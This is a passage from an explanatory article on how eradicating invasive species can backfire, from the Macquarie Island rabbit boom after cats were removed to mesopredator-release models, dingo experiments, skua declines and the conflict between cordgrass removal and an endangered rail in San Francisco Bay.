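| 2003–2006 | None | Out of date, then used up | Peak of about 222,000 |

The record contains no period when cats were absent and the virus was plentiful and fully effective, so nobody can say whether the virus alone would have kept the rabbits scarce.

The period before 1978 gives better evidence of what would have happened if the managers had left the cats on the island. There were cats then but no effective virus, and rabbits were more numerous than at any time since. The cats would therefore probably have failed to contain the rabbits again once the virus ran out. They might have delayed the boom or reduced its peak, because rabbits were few in 2000 and predators have most effect when numbers are low. On this evidence, removing the cats helped determine when the boom came and perhaps how large it was, but some increase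 was likely anyway.

The timing of the boom doesn't clearly show what caused it. Rabbits began to increase in the mid to late 1990s, before the last cat died, but hunters were already killing cats in large numbers, so cat control could still have contributed. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, a study of the island's albatrosses, dates intensive cat control to 1996. The early increase also began before the virus supply failed in 1999, so a shortage of virus can't explain it. Kirkpatrick thought the virus's expiry date fitted the boom better than the death of the last cat, but the dates are only a year or two apart and the rise had begun before both.

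After 2005 rabbit numbers fell again, to about 136,000 by 2010, even though the island had no cats and little or no working virus. Terauds and colleagues think the rabbits had probably eaten too much of their own food, which would make this a case of overshoot. Dowding's group had cited the start of this decline as evidence that something other than cats could limit rabbits. That is true, but as Bergstrom's team pointed out, a boom caused by removing the cats could have ended the same way.

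Terauds and his co-authors did not attribute the boom to a single cause. They said a proper test would need a population model covering predation, food, weather and control measures together, and that work on one was under way. Kirkpatrick called the disagreement "unresolvable". He had a stake in it, since Bergstrom's team had dismissed a suggestion in one of his papers that the virus was losing its effect. But the record supports him on this point, because it includes no years with an effective virus and no cats, and later counts can't fill that gap.

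Macquarie is therefore a weaker example of prey release than its reputation suggests. It better illustrates the danger of losing two controls on the same pest at once. The managers knew that rabbits might increase, and their 1996 plan for removing the cats included money for the virus. Dowding's group say the size of the increase surprised them because nobody knew, when the eradication began, that the virus would become unavailable. Bergstrom and colleagues reply that the plan covered the risk in a single sentence, and that managers who took it seriously might have worked much harder on other rabbit controls as soon as they heard that virus production was ending.

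### The disputed A$24 million

The A$24 million that Bergstrom's team cited was roughly the budget for eradicating the island's remaining rabbits, rats and mice, though it is often taken as the cost of removing the cats. Dowding and colleagues objected that the managers had intended since 1991 to eradicate these animals, or control them over the long term, once suitable methods existed. Most of the money would go on bait, transport and aerial spreading. Those costs depend mainly on the size of the island and would have been similar with or without cats, however many rabbits there were.

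This is a strong objection to counting the whole sum as damage caused by the cat eradication. The boom may still have affected when the governments spent the money. According to Terauds and colleagues, the stripped slopes put considerable pressure on government agencies to act. Without that pressure, the project might have waited years for funding. The A$24 million also does not measure ecological harm, such as the erosion and the threat to the four plant species that Tasmania listed as endangered. Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of the boom alone.

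### Removing rabbits, rats and mice together

Planning for the joint eradication began in late 2004, after New Zealand had cleared Norway rats from Campbell Island, another large, remote island in the Southern Ocean. Springer, who worked for Tasmania's parks service, describes the project in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016). Macquarie covers 12,785 hectares. When planning started, the largest island anyone had cleared of ship rats covered about 1,000 hectares, and the largest cleared of mice covered about 800.

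All three species would eat the same poisoned cereal bait, so targeting them together was cheaper. It also avoided the problem that had followed the cat eradication, because no destructive mammal would be left to multiply when the others died.

The first attempt failed because of the weather. Helicopters began dropping bait in June 2010, but low cloud and high winds grounded them for three weeks at a stretch. The team gave up in July after covering about 8 per cent of the island. Continuing into spring would have poisoned more of the returning wildlife. Even this limited baiting killed seabirds that scavenge carcasses, and the federal environment department ordered a review, which concluded that abandoning the project would do more harm to the island than finishing it.

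Before baiting again, the managers introduced a second virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, by putting it on grated carrot at ten sites in February 2011. It killed an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the rabbits within a few months. The carcasses had time to rot or be eaten before the baiting began, and scavengers could eat them safely because the virus infects only rabbits. This seems to have protected the birds. Staff found 0.93 dead birds per hectare baited after the partial baiting of 2010, but only 0.11 in 2011, even though they searched harder.

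From May to July 2011, four helicopters spread bait over the whole island twice, with a third drop where rabbits had been especially dense or rats were likely to live. Hunters with trained dogs then looked for survivors. Springer had expected more than a hundred rabbits to survive, but the teams found and killed only 13, the last of them a litter of four in November 2011. They kept searching until March 2014 and covered more than 92,000 km on foot. In April 2014 the parks service declared the island free of all three species. The project cost about A$20 million, less than its budget of A$24.7 million.

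### Recovery up to 2026

The vegetation recovered quickly. By 2014, botanists had recorded substantial regrowth of tussock grass, Macquarie Island cabbage and other large herbs. Ten years later, the wildlife biologist Kris Carlyon walked the length of the island and told the Australian Antarctic Division, in *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*, that he had found tussocks twice his height. Denser tussock has also made albatross nesting slopes more stable.

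Much of this evidence consists of photographs and the impressions of people who know the island well. Springer says a lack of money hampered systematic study of the recovery. The evidence that the tussock came back is still strong, because the change is large and regrowth followed the removal of rabbits in many places. The regrowth supports Dowding's prediction that the vegetation would recover, but it came only after an eradication that the two governments might have delayed or refused to fund.

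Seabirds began to return before the rabbits and rats were gone. Blue petrels had disappeared from the main island by the 1970s, and an estimated 500 to 600 pairs survived on rock stacks offshore in 1999. By 2018 there were about 5,600 pairs, some of them back on the main island, according to a Hindustan Times account of a 2024 study by Bird, Fuller and Shaw. The population grew by about 14 per cent a year. Grey petrels also returned, and their population has been growing by about 10 per cent a year, though it is still only in the low hundreds.

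The effect of the cats is clearest in white-headed petrels. In the 1970s, cats ate an estimated 11,000 of these birds each year, and only 15 per cent of nests produced a chick that survived to fly. *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off as seabirds come back*, in The Conversation, reports that there are now about 12,800 pairs and that about 80 per cent of nests succeed. The researchers think the species was probably close to extinction on the island before the cats were removed. White-headed petrels and Antarctic prions, the most common of the four petrel species they studied, are both increasing by only about 1 per cent a year.

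These surveys can't show how much of the recovery is due to removing cats and how much to later removing rats and rabbits. But blue petrels were digging burrows on the main island in 1999, and grey petrels were breeding there by 2000, when rats were still eating eggs and chicks. Removing the cats evidently allowed some birds to return even while rabbits were destroying the vegetation. Cats had already helped drive two native land birds extinct.

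Not every species has benefited. The bait killed giant petrels and skuas, and skuas have also lost the rabbits they used to eat. Gentoo penguins are declining for unknown reasons. In October 2026 Australia confirmed the island's first case of H5N1 bird flu, in an elephant seal and a kelp gull, according to Khaleej Times' *Australia confirms first H5N1 bird flu case on sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island* (2026). The disease killed more than 13,000 seal pups on Heard Island, Australia's other large sub-Antarctic island. If it spreads among Macquarie's seabirds, future counts will be a less reliable measure of what the eradications achieved.

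## When removing a large predator releases smaller ones

Hunters killed the last cats on Macquarie Island while ship rats remained, which risked an increase in rats (mesopredator release) as well as a rabbit boom. At least 80 islands have both introduced cats and introduced rats, according to *Cats protecting birds revisited* (Fan, Kuang and Feng, 2005), and managers generally target the cats first.

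When removing a large predator releases a smaller one, a native species is worse off overall only if the smaller predator's extra damage exceeds the damage the larger one used to do.

### Coyotes and cats in Californian canyons

The idea dates from 1988, when Soulé and colleagues tried to explain why birds were vanishing from canyons in coastal southern California. Housing had replaced most of the native sage scrub, leaving the steep-sided canyons as isolated patches of habitat in a city. The team proposed that coyotes were disappearing from the canyons, that foxes, skunks, raccoons, opossums and pet cats were becoming more common as a result, and that these smaller predators were eating the birds.

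Crooks and Soulé (1999), in *Mesopredator release and avifaunal extinctions in a fragmented system*, tested this in 28 canyons of 2 to 102 hectares that development had cut off 11 to 95 years earlier. They checked animal-tracking stations, set 250 metres apart, for five days each season and counted how many of eight scrub-breeding bird species survived in each canyon. Smaller predators were more than twice as abundant in canyons that coyotes never visited (average track index 1.17, against 0.52 elsewhere), and canyons with coyotes had more bird species.

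Canyons without coyotes also tend to be small, which is itself bad for birds, so Crooks and Soulé used regression to control for each canyon's size, age and isolation. The presence of coyotes still strongly predicted bird diversity (P < 0.001). The link between cats and birds was weaker (P = 0.08), and a canyon's size and age mattered more than the number of cats. Coyotes may therefore have been partly a sign of good habitat.

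Changes within a canyon over time give better evidence, because its size and age hardly change from one season to the next. In the 13 canyons where coyotes came and went, smaller predators were more active in the seasons when coyotes were away (P = 0.002). Cats, foxes and skunks showed this pattern, but opossums and raccoons did not clearly do so.

The researchers also surveyed residents and estimated that about 35 hunting cats lived around a canyon bordered by 100 houses. Owners said each cat brought home an average of 15 birds a year, which adds up to about 525 birds. Some bird populations in these canyons numbered no more than ten, so even a small share of those kills could have eliminated a species from a canyon.

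But pet cats are unusual among smaller predators because their owners feed them, so they keep hunting even when birds are scarce. Coyotes killed a quarter of the radio-collared cats, but 46 per cent of owners also kept their cats in more when they thought coyotes were about. Part of the "release" therefore came from owners letting their cats out more when they thought coyotes were absent. The study is good evidence that a large predator can restrain smaller ones, but weak evidence of how fast rats multiply on an island without cats.

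In *The Rise of the Mesopredator*, Prugh, Stoner and colleagues (2009) found that the ranges of all the top predators they examined in North America had shrunk over 200 years, while the ranges of 60 per cent of the smaller predators had grown. These changes fit the idea that losing large predators releases smaller ones, but people also cleared forests and spread farms and towns during that time, which could have helped the smaller animals whether or not wolves were present.

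### How much worse the rats would have to become

Suppose cats on an island kill 3,000 seabird chicks a year and rats kill 2,000, for a total of 5,000. If managers remove the cats, the birds do worse than before only if the rats then kill more than 5,000 chicks a year, which is 2.5 times their previous number.

The release factor is the rats' toll after the cats have gone divided by their toll before. Removing the cats makes things worse when:

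release factor > 1 + (cats' toll ÷ rats' toll)

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 1 + 3,000/2,000 = 2.5. If the cats had taken 4,500 chicks and the rats 500, the rats' toll would have to grow tenfold. If the cats had taken 500 and the rats 4,500, an increase of just over 11 per cent would be enough. The danger is therefore greatest where cats eat few chicks but kill many rats.

The release factor measures growth in the number of chicks rats eat, which can differ from growth in the number of rats. Rats might triple while each one eats fewer chicks, perhaps because they find more seeds and insects. Rats also can't eat more chicks than hatch. If 6,000 hatch each year on the imaginary island, the number rats eat can at most triple, so removing the cats does harm only if the factor is between 2.5 and 3.

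### The equations for cats, rats and birds

Predicting the release factor requires a model of how the three populations affect one another. Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara published the best-known one in 1999, in *Cats protecting birds*. Fan and colleagues reprint its equations, which are given here with two of the fractions rearranged:

dB/dt = r_b B(1 − B/K_b) − η_b R × B/(S + B) − μ_b C × B/(B + R)

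dR/dt = r_r R(1 − R/(S/η_s + B/η_b)) − μ_r C × R/(B + R)

dC/dt = r_c C(1 − C/(B/μ_b + R/μ_r))

*B*, *R* and *C* are the numbers of birds, rats and cats, and the left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which that number changes. Each *r* is the rate at which one species multiplies when nothing limits it. *K*_b is the number of birds the island can support, and *S* is the amount of other food available to rats, such as seeds, leaves and insects. A rat eats birds at rate *η*_b and other food at rate *η*_s. A cat eats birds at rate *μ*_b and rats at rate *μ*_r.

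In the first equation, the bird population grows more slowly as it approaches *K*_b and loses birds to both rats and cats. The fraction B/(S + B) is the share of birds in the rats' food supply, so rats eat fewer birds when other food is plentiful. The fraction B/(B + R) is the share of birds in the cats' prey, so a large rat population draws cats away from birds. The second equation limits rats to the number their food can support, which is S/η_s on other food plus B/η_b on birds, and subtracts the rats that cats kill. The third equation limits cats by their food supply in the same way, but has no predation term because nothing eats them.

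Setting *C* to zero shows what happens to the birds without cats. Once birds are scarce, the rats live mainly on other food and settle at about S/η_s. Each rat then eats about η_b B/S birds, so the rats together remove a fraction η_b/η_s of the birds per unit of time. The birds can't recover if they multiply more slowly than that:

r_b < η_b/η_s

Removing the cats therefore wipes out the birds if this condition holds and the cats had kept rats scarce enough for the birds to survive. The amount of other food, *S*, cancels out because more food supports more rats, but each rat then eats proportionally fewer birds.

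A small difference in what rats eat can decide whether a petrel population survives. In *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey*, Russell, Lecomte and colleagues (2009) set the petrels' growth rate at 0.03 a year and assume each rat eats up to 8 fledglings or 300 items of other food. The ratio of 8 to 300 is about 0.027, just below the growth rate, so the petrels would barely survive. If each rat ate up to 10 fledglings, the ratio would rise to 0.033 and the petrels would die out. This is only an illustration, because Courchamp's equations do not distinguish chicks from adults.

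Fan and colleagues found several faults in the equations. On an island with no birds, for example, each cat kills rats at the same rate however few rats are left. They built a new model in which cats and rats divide their time between searching for food, handling it and getting in the way of their own kind. They distinguished severe release, in which the rats exterminate the birds after the cats are gone, from mild release, in which the birds survive in smaller numbers. Severe release occurs when:

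d_r < b_2(1 − rσ/a_1)

Here *d*_r is the rats' natural death rate, *b*_2 is how fast they multiply on food other than birds, *r* is the birds' growth rate, *a*_1 is how efficiently rats find birds, and *σ* measures how much rats interfere with one another. The birds are in danger if rats live long, multiply quickly on other food and hunt birds efficiently. In one of the team's simulations, the right-hand side is 0.375 and the rats' death rate is 0.15, and the birds die out after the cats are removed. In another, the values are 0.25 and 0.3, and the birds decline but don't die out. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real island. Fan and colleagues also found cases in which removing the cats helped the birds.

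A simpler model leads back to the comparison of tolls. Takimoto and Nishijima (2022), in *A simple theory for the mesopredator release effect*, treat the number of top predators as something managers set, and find two conditions for harm. In terms of cats and rats, the first is:

a K_M α_M/r_M > α_P

The right-hand side, *α*_P, is the rate at which one cat kills birds, which is what the birds gain when managers remove that cat. The left-hand side is what the birds lose to the extra rats that survive without it. Removing a cat lets the rat population rise by *K*_M *α*_M/*r*_M, where *K*_M is the number of rats the island can support, *α*_M is the rate at which a cat kills rats, and *r*_M is how fast rats multiply. Each extra rat kills birds at rate *a*.

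The second condition is α_M/r_M > α_P/r_P, where *r*_P is the birds' growth rate. Cats must reduce the rats more than the birds, after allowing for how fast each can replace its losses. Cats and seabirds are unlikely to meet this condition. Russell and colleagues use growth rates of 4 a year for rats and 0.03 for petrels, so a cat would have to be more than 133 times as likely to kill any given rat as any given petrel. For a small land bird that breeds quickly, the required ratio would be much lower.

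Food supply makes it harder to predict whether removing a large predator will release smaller ones. Rogers and Heard (2000), in *The Mesopredator Release Hypothesis*, expected release to be most likely where few of the predators are omnivores, but rats eat almost anything. Takimoto and Nishijima show that other food can increase or reduce the harm to birds, because it can support more rats but also draw each rat away from the birds.

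### Why adult birds matter more than chicks

Cats kill adult seabirds as well as chicks, whereas rats mostly kill chicks. Russell and colleagues included this difference in their model, which used a medium-sized petrel that spends its first five years at sea.

By their figures, 66 per cent of fledglings survive the first stage of life and 80 per cent of young birds survive each of the next five years. Only about 22 per cent therefore reach breeding age (0.66 × 0.8⁵), so it takes about 4.6 fledglings to replace one adult. Suppose the cats on the imaginary island take 1,000 adults a year as well as 3,000 chicks. If each adult counts as 4.6 chicks, and chicks are treated as fledglings, the cats' toll is equivalent to 7,600 chicks a year. The rats' toll would then have to grow 4.8 times before removing the cats did harm, which is impossible if only 6,000 chicks hatch.

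The simulations produced the same result. Rats alone reduced the petrels to a lower but stable number, whereas cats wiped them out within 50 years, with or without rats. Killing 80 per cent of the cats each year, which effectively eradicated them in about five years, saved the petrels, but killing 20 per cent a year did not. Rat numbers rose sharply only when the rats had plenty of other food, and even then the rats hardly slowed the petrels' recovery. Russell and colleagues concluded that concern about mesopredator release should not delay the eradication of cats from islands with long-lived seabirds.

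This conclusion is partly built into the model, which sets the share of chicks in a rat's diet according to their share of the available food. When Russell and colleagues gave the simulated rats ten times as much other food to produce a large release, each rat therefore ate far fewer chicks. Real rats often prefer birds to plants, as the team acknowledges, which would make a rat boom more dangerous. The team also varied its estimates by only 10 per cent, which is little for something as variable as the number of chicks a rat eats.

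Field evidence still favours their conclusion for seabirds. Adult seabirds on one tropical island survived better after managers removed the cats but not the rats, and seabirds also benefited overall on Ascension Island and Wake Atoll. On Macquarie, two petrel species began to return before the rats were gone. Some of these cases are hard to interpret because managers were also controlling rats while they eradicated the cats.

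The result does not extend to every bird. Storm petrels are so small that rats can kill the adults, and small land birds die younger and depend more on breeding well each year. Russell and colleagues said that short-lived, fast-breeding species needed further study.

### Cook's petrels on Little Barrier Island

The best field evidence that removing cats can harm a seabird's breeding comes from Little Barrier Island in New Zealand, where Cook's petrels nested alongside introduced cats and Pacific rats. A 25-year study by Rayner and colleagues, published in 2007, covered periods with cats and rats, with rats only, and with neither. The petrels' breeding success fell considerably after managers eradicated the cats, and improved only after they eradicated the rats too.

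Rats are the most likely cause of the drop, which Rayner's team found only at high altitude. Differences between years on one island could also come from changes in the ocean, because seabirds raise fewer chicks when food at sea is scarce. But poor feeding at sea should have affected nests at low altitude too, and the recovery after the rats had gone is further evidence that they caused the drop.

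Rayner and colleagues suggested that rats did more damage high on the island because other food was scarcer there. Takimoto and Nishijima similarly argue that plentiful food lower down may have kept rats away from the petrels. This explains why each rat was more dangerous at high altitude, but not why removing the cats made the problem worse there. If food was already limiting the rats, losing their predator should have had little effect on their numbers. Perhaps cats still kept rat numbers at high altitude below what the food could support, or perhaps the rats became bolder once the cats were gone. Petrel breeding records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

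The study also can't show that the petrel population would have been better off with the cats because, as Russell and colleagues point out, it included no data on adult survival. If the cats had been killing breeding birds, each adult saved by removing them would have made up for four or five lost fledglings. The lower breeding success was still a loss, and it lasted until managers dealt with the rats.

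### The dispute over dingoes

Island studies usually follow one eradication with nothing to compare it to, but Australian researchers have tried to test mesopredator release with experiments on dingoes. Dingoes are dogs that reached Australia less than 3,500 years ago but have been there long enough for biologists to regard them as naturalised natives. They weigh about 16 kg on average, against 7 kg for the introduced red fox and 3 kg for the feral cat. Farmers kill dingoes to protect livestock. If dingoes suppress foxes and cats, which are a main cause of Australia's many mammal extinctions, killing dingoes may endanger native mammals.

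Several groups hold that dingoes suppress smaller predators. ConservationBytes' *Classics* (2010) cites Johnson and colleagues (2007) as showing that dingoes suppress both cats and foxes. Brook, Johnson and Ritchie (2012), in *Effects of predator control on behaviour of an apex predator*, compared pairs of properties with and without dingo control. Cats tended to be more common where dingoes were scarcer, and seemed to avoid places that dingoes often visited. On properties with dingo control, dingoes were also less active at dusk and cats were more active then. Dingo control could therefore lead cats to hunt native animals more, even if the number of cats stayed the same.

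The pairing makes this evidence stronger than a simple comparison of places with and without dingoes. But landowners chose where to control dingoes, and the properties where they did may differ in other ways that affect cats, such as the livestock kept there.

Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*, reached the opposite conclusion. In earlier experiments, researchers had repeatedly poisoned dingoes in open country and found no increase in foxes or cats. Johnson and others replied in 2014 that this was not a fair test, because dingoes soon moved back in. Newsome and colleagues also called for experiments in fenced areas, where dingo numbers could be kept low. Castle's team ran such an experiment on two groups of Queensland livestock farms with dingo-proof fences, one enclosing 3,763 square kilometres near Morven and the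 other 2,265 near Tambo.

At each site the researchers compared the fenced area with similar land outside. They raked smooth plots of sand along tracks and roads, and counted the footprints left by dingoes, foxes, cats and goannas (large lizards) over three successive days. They did this three times a year for four to five years.

At Morven, trappers removed 354 dingoes in the year after the fence was finished. The sand plots inside the fence soon recorded no dingoes, while dingoes increased outside. Foxes, cats and goannas did not increase inside relative to outside. At Tambo, dingoes declined more slowly inside the fence than outside, so the removal had not worked and the site could not be used to test the theory. The researchers concluded that dingoes do not hold down foxes, cats or goannas at the population level.

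The Morven results are strong evidence against a large, rapid release. Castle and colleagues cite a review which concluded that smaller predators increase fourfold for each unit of decline in a top predator. An effect that large would probably have shown up at Morven, but a smaller one might not have. The sand plots inside the fence recorded only about one fox track and two cat tracks per hundred plot-nights, and those outside never recorded a fox. After the team excluded surveys from a severe drought, the main comparison rested on 12 surveys. With so little data, cats could have increased by a third without anyone being able to tell.

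Bait laid for dingoes also kills foxes and sometimes cats, so the campaign may have held down the animals it was supposed to release. Castle and colleagues answered that other researchers had claimed that dingo control causes release despite the same problem. Their complaint about inconsistency is fair, but their own experiment still has the problem. Their result is more useful for judging what dingo control does as farmers practise it than what would happen if dingoes alone disappeared.

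Footprints in sand also don't show the time of day, so the experiment could not have detected the shift towards dusk that Brook and colleagues reported. Castle and colleagues did not measure fear directly, but thought that any lasting effect would have shown up as more tracks. They also argued that foxes and cats had colonised Australia despite the dingoes, which shows that dingoes can't exclude them, though they might still make them scarcer.

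The two camps had argued bitterly for years before this experiment. Castle's team called the belief that dingoes suppress smaller predators "romantic" and "religious", and said that all the evidence for it was correlational. They are right that nobody had shown foxes or cats increasing after a measured removal of dingoes, with an untreated area for comparison. But one working site with few foxes is not enough to show that removing dingoes never has this effect. They accept that it might, and name Yellowstone's wolves as the clearest case of a large predator suppressing smaller ones.

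Managers also can't infer much about cats and rats from a null result for dingoes. Dingoes kill foxes and cats only occasionally, whereas rats can be a staple food for island cats. In Russell and colleagues' model, each cat can kill up to 244 rats a year. Even so, rats breed so fast that heavy predation may not reduce their numbers much.

### Weka and tītī after the rats had gone

Removing a smaller predator can also release a larger one. Weka, flightless birds native to New Zealand, weigh up to 1.4 kg and eat fruit, insects, eggs and chicks. People took them to some of the Tītī Islands, off Stewart Island, more than a century ago, probably as food for Māori families who visit to harvest the chicks of the tītī, a burrow-nesting seabird. Ship rats later kept weka scarce on Taukihepa, the largest of these islands, apparently by eating their eggs or chicks. Managers eradicated the rats in 2006,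 and weka have increased substantially since.

Carpenter, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a native avian predator (weka; Gallirallus australis) and colony density*, asked whether this had harmed the tītī. In the 2024–25 breeding season they followed 126 nests at three sites with weka and two without, using trail cameras and a camera probe inside the burrows. On average, an egg had a 73 per cent chance of producing a chick that survived until the last check, shortly before fledging. Weka had no clear effect on this chance, though the estimate was very uncertain.

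Breeding success on Taukihepa was lower, at 62 per cent. It had been 81 per cent in 2003, when the island still had rats. If weka caused the difference, removing the rats harmed the tītī, which rats had rarely eaten. But Carpenter and colleagues warn that very little can be inferred from two seasons, because conditions at sea change breeding success from year to year. The 2003 figure also comes from sites where rats had been briefly suppressed, so it doesn't represent breeding success with rats at their normal numbers.

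The low average on Taukihepa comes from one of its two study sites, Parekiore, where only 39 per cent of eggs succeeded. At the other, Manu Maaka, more than 80 per cent did. People hunt weka at Manu Maaka but not at Parekiore, and the cameras at Parekiore detected weka more often. This pattern would fit release if hunting had partly replaced the rats as a check on weka, but it could also be due to chance or some other difference between the sites. The cameras filmed weka taking chicks from only four of the monitored nests, though many cameras failed for part of the season. Some of those chicks might have starved anyway, and the eggs that weka carried off may already have been abandoned.

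Carpenter and colleagues think that very large colonies can withstand the losses, because a limited number of weka can eat only so many chicks. If tītī decline for other reasons, such as warmer seas or fishing, the same number of weka would eat a larger share of the chicks. Killing the weka would also do harm, because the Stewart Island subspecies is more threatened than the tītī and now thrives only on islands cleared of introduced mammals. The decision belongs to Rakiura Māori, the islands' guardians, who disagree about whether the weka should stay.

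## Native species that had come to depend on the invader

On Taukihepa, any harm to the tītī came from weka, which increased after managers eradicated the rats. A dependent species can decline even when no other species increases, because it has lost what the invader supplied. Removing all the invaders together doesn't prevent this. Eradicating rabbits, rats and mice together on Macquarie Island left a native predator short of food.

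### Brown skuas after the rabbits

Brown skuas are large, gull-like seabirds that hunt and scavenge, and they are Macquarie's main predator on land. They ate many rabbits during the breeding season, and sometimes worked in pairs to catch young ones fleeing a burrow. In *Bottom-up effect of eradications*, Travers, Lea and colleagues (2020) used ten years of surveys to find out what happened to the skuas when the rabbits disappeared. From the 2009–10 season, the team counted nests in four areas early each summer and surviving chicks later on. They also compared carbon and nitrogen isotopes in the chicks' feathers with those in possible prey to estimate what the parents had been eating and feeding them.

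Nest density fell from 7.14 per square kilometre before the eradication to 3.73 in the first three years after it, a drop of 48 per cent. Over the next four years it averaged 4.46, or 62 per cent of the original figure. Accounts of the study often report a recovery to 75 per cent, as IMAS's *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island* does, but that was the peak. (IMAS is the University of Tasmania's marine and Antarctic institute, where Travers did the work.)

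Breeding success fell further than the number of nests and hardly recovered. The average number of chicks per nest dropped from 1.01 to as low as 0.38. If the lowest figures for nests and chicks apply to the same years, skuas in the surveyed areas were raising about 80 per cent fewer chicks than before. The partial recovery in nests may not mean that the population is recovering. Skuas live for many years, and birds without a territory can take over vacant ones, so the number of nests can rise for a while even if pairs are raising too few chicks to replace themselves.

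The poison makes these figures harder to interpret. It killed at least 500 skuas, most of which had probably eaten poisoned rabbits. Searchers found 230 of them after the abandoned baiting of 2010, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Managing the cost of pest eradication*. To separate the two causes, Travers and his co-authors modelled how far nest numbers would have fallen from the loss of rabbits alone, and compared this with the actual fall. The loss of rabbits explained the initial decline in three of the four areas, and poisoning explained up to 95 per cent of it in the fourth, on the west coast, according to a factsheet from the Threatened Species Recovery Hub, an Australian government research programme.

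The accuracy of this division depends on the model and the baseline used to calculate it. Baiting began in June 2010, so the surveys included only one breeding season before any skuas had eaten poison. Rabbits were still numerous that season, and the island may have held more skua nests than usual.

The number of chicks per nest is better evidence that losing the rabbits harmed the skuas. Poison reduces the number of nests but should have little effect on how many chicks surviving pairs raise, except perhaps where a bird has to find a new mate. Yet breeding success stayed low for seven years after the eradication. It also fell most in areas far from penguin colonies, where skuas had little else to eat. On the north-west coast it dropped by 87 per cent, and the area went from the most productive of the four to the least.

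Travers (2021) tracked breeding adults by GPS for *The diet, breeding, and ecological role of brown skuas Stercorarius antarcticus lönnbergi* and found a likely explanation. In areas where skuas had relied heavily on rabbits, the birds now foraged for longer and farther from the nest, and most failed to raise a chick.

### Rabbits in place of petrels

Mary-Anne Lea, one of Travers's co-authors, told IMAS that rabbits may have kept skua numbers near their level before sealers arrived. Skuas probably ate large numbers of burrowing petrels at that time. Cats and rats then destroyed most of the petrels, and skuas ate rabbits instead, so the eradication took away their replacement food. Before the eradication, people had assumed that rabbits inflated the skua population, in which case the decline would only have returned it to its natural size.

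Nobody counted skuas before 1810, so ecologists can't directly test whether their numbers were artificially high before the eradication. The number of breeding skuas fell to its lowest on record, but the records cover only the period after people had changed the island. The answer still affects how to judge the eradication, because a fall to the natural number would not be much of a loss to conservation, whereas a fall well below it would be.

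If Lea is right, the skuas need the petrels back, but petrels recover slowly. Even a population growing by 10 per cent a year, as Macquarie's grey petrels have been, takes about seven years to double. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Winters return grey petrels continue to recolonise Macquarie Island* reports that in 2026 rangers began resurveying grey petrel sites unmonitored since 2018. A new island-wide estimate will take several years. Researchers writing in The Conversation expect seabirds to need decades to fill their former ecological roles.

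Hungry skuas could prevent that recovery by eating the few petrels that return. Travers tested this with Antarctic prions, a small burrowing petrel, by comparing the density of their burrows with the feathers left where skuas had killed them. Skuas killed few prions where prions were scarce and hunted them more heavily only where they were common. Ecologists call this a Type III functional response, which gives small colonies a chance to grow. Travers estimated that skuas, hunting as they do now, could affect the recovery of only about 3.5 per cent of burrowing petrel species, those with the slowest growth rates. The petrels should therefore be able to recover despite the skuas, though many skuas may breed poorly in the meantime.

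### An endangered rail in invasive cordgrass

In San Francisco Bay, a federal agency stopped part of the eradication of an invasive cordgrass because an endangered bird was nesting in it. Cordgrasses are tall tidal-marsh grasses in the genus *Spartina*. Rohmer and Kerr (2025) report in *2023-2024 Monitoring and Treatment Report* that the bay had four foreign cordgrasses by the early 1970s. One crossed with the native cordgrass, and their offspring crossed again with both parents. The hybrids were vigorous and fertile, and spread through marshes and onto the mudflats where shorebirds feed. Biologists feared that the hybrids might eventually eliminate the native cordgrass.

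In 2000 the California State Coastal Conservancy and the US Fish and Wildlife Service set up the Invasive Spartina Project to eradicate the invasive cordgrasses. At their peak in 2005, the cordgrasses covered 805 acres, not counting the gaps between stems.

The bird is the California Ridgway's rail, formerly called the California clapper rail. It now lives only in the tidal marshes around the bay, where it needs plants thick enough to hide its nest and shelter it at high tide. UC Davis' *When Eradicating Invasive Species Threatens Endangered Species Recovery* describes how the rail came to depend on the hybrid for nesting as urban development and the hybrid took over its native habitat. According to the University of Delaware's *Conflicting conservation goals* (2014), the invader's "removal and existence" both threaten the rail.

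Rail numbers fell by almost half between 2005 and 2011, while crews were killing the hybrid across the bay. In 2011 and 2012 the Fish and Wildlife Service restricted treatment at 11 sites, mostly on the eastern shore.

The halt preserved nesting cover but allowed the hybrid to recover. At Fan Marsh, the hybrid returned to its original extent over 12 years without treatment and spread across all the marsh habitat. Untreated stands also shed seed onto neighbouring sites. By 2022, the restricted sites still awaiting full treatment held 87 per cent of the invasive cordgrass left in the bay.

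### A schedule that leaves the rail somewhere to nest

Lampert and colleagues published a model of this conflict in *Science* in 2014. It calculates the least expensive schedule for killing the hybrid and planting native cordgrass while keeping enough habitat for the rail throughout. Without the habitat requirement, the best policy is to do both as fast as possible. Delay lets the hybrid spread, which makes eradication more expensive, and early planting gives the native grass more time to grow. But when managers must also protect the rail, the best policy in the model is less intensive treatment over a longer period.

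For example, suppose a marsh has 100 acres of hybrid cordgrass and no native cordgrass, and the rails need 60 acres of either kind. Crews can kill 40 acres of hybrid right away. After that, they can kill another acre only when an acre of native grass has grown to replace it. If planting and natural spread add 6 acres of native grass a year, clearing the remaining 60 acres of hybrid takes ten years. Buying more herbicide wouldn't shorten the wait, but planting more native grass might. The drawback of this slower schedule is that crews would have to keep the remaining hybrid from spreading during those ten years.

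Alan Hastings, who helped develop the model, told UC Davis that managers therefore need more freedom over when they spend money. An agency that has to use a grant within two or three years would tend to spend it on killing the hybrid, because native plants can't fill a marsh that quickly.

Crews in the bay killed the hybrid quickly for six years and then had to stop at the sites where rails most needed it, an approach the model doesn't recommend. Stopping keeps cover for the rails, but unless managers also restore native plants, the birds will be just as dependent on the hybrid when treatment restarts. The model also relies on an estimate of how much cover the rails need. Managers could lose the birds if the estimate is too low, and the hybrid would have more time to spread if it is too high.

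### Rails since removal resumed

The Fish and Wildlife Service has since allowed treatment to resume in stages. It divided the 11 restricted sites into 15 and authorised full treatment at nine of them in 2018 and at the other six in 2023, with start dates for those six up to 2027. Alongside this treatment, the Invasive Spartina Project planted more than 18,000 native plants at eight sites in its latest season and built seven small islands where rails can shelter at high tide. By 2024 only 19 acres of invasive cordgrass remained in the bay.

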